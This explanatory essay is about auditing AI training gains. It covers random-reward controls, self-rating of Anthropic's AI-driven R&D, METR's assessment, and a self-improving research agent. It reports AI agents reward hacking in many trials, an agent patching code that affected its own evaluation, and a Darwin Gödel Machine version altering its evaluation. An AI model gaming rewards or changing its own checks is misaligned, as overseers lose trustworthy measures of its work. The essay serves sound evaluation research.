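Even a real gain on a sound test can mislead an auditor about its cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) described language models that improved at mathematics when their rewards had nothing to do with correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

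There are several competing explanations. One is clipping, a common limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 5 percent can rise only to 6 percent. For a token at 90 percent, the cap would be 108 percent, which is impossible to reach, so clipping never limits its rise. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in the style of code, which seems to help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

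The model may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with meaningless rewards leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, even its score against a correct answer key would overstate the improvement.

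Memorised test problems are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because a later experiment found large gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. Each string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent, but the result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the required format, as seems to have happened in some of the self-training experiments.

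Given these results, an audit should include a control run with random rewards. In the MATH-500 experiment, subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points to attribute to information about correctness, assuming that the two effects add up. An internal reward that raised the same model's score by 21 points would have done no better than random rewards.

For a majority-vote reward, the control should also match the number of rewarded answers. If five of eight answers agree, the control run would reward five at random. This keeps the strength of the updates about the same but removes the connection between the reward and the vote. Repeating both runs with another model family, and testing on problems written after the models were trained, would help rule out memorised answers.

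### When a company's models rate its own research

The same questions arise when AI developers estimate how much their systems contribute to building the next generation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous work). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It put none at level 5.

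Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk and that no standard method exists.

Even modest rating errors could change the estimate. If raters wrongly place 10 percent of lower-level work at level 4 and miss 10 percent of the work that belongs there, a true share of 20 percent would produce a measured share of 26 percent, because 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26.

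The measured share in February was below 1 percent, which would have been impossible if the raters had wrongly promoted 10 percent of the work that month. This provides some reassurance, but only if the raters and records were comparable in February and August. Claude may have written more of the records by August, and it might describe its own role differently than a human colleague would. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the records without seeing the models' ratings.

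There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to raise this index, so the estimate is not an example of reward hacking. It measures who does the work, not how much faster or better the research becomes.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. The estimate is based on benchmarks with easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work.

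METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It had found earlier that such impressions can be wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity. It is still a good reason not to treat human impressions as ground truth.

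An outside audit also depends on what the company allows it to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. METR did disagree with the company's public account on at least one point. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

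### What each check can miss

No single check covers every way in which a score can mislead:

| Check | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Lucky winners and memorised answers | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden tests |
| Transfer to a new setting | Tricks that depend on one benchmark | Flaws common to both settings |
| Outside verifiers | Wrong answers, however persuasive | Valid work that is useless, or errors outside the specification |
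| Human reading | Exploits that pass every test | Subtle errors, and anything in code too long to review |
| Controls | Gains that the reward did not cause | Whether a gain caused by the reward serves the intended goal |

Transfer tests can also give false alarms. An agent may become much better at one useful task without improving at others, and the gain is still real if that task was the intended goal.

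Srikanth and colleagues, who also work at Weco AI, combined several of these checks. Over eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent. The agent saw only public scores while working on its tasks, and the system used private scores to decide which rewrites to keep. It accepted seven, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The private scores had guided the selection, so the researchers then tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in it. The final agent did better than the original on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks didn't cover. It also matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. This is good evidence of real improvement, although the company was testing its own product.

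The researchers also measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of kernels and training programs. The original agent hacked the reward in 21 cases (55 percent), the final agent in 12 (32 percent), and the human-built agent in 15 (39 percent). The improvement over the original is substantial, but a difference of three cases is too small to show that the final agent hacks less than the human-built one.

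Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put an agent from midway through the run in charge of further rewrites and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. After three runs each, the average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They concluded that they could not tell which agent was better and that doing enough further runs to find out would be prohibitively expensive.

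Reading the final agent's code revealed changes that could not be seen in its scores. The agent had added a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the outside tests, it never changed a choice. The agent had also added a patch that affected its own evaluation. The patch stopped one task's scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. The researchers regard this as a repair, which seems right. But version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine had also changed how its evaluation worked, and in both cases someone had to read the code to tell whether the change was a repair or a hack.
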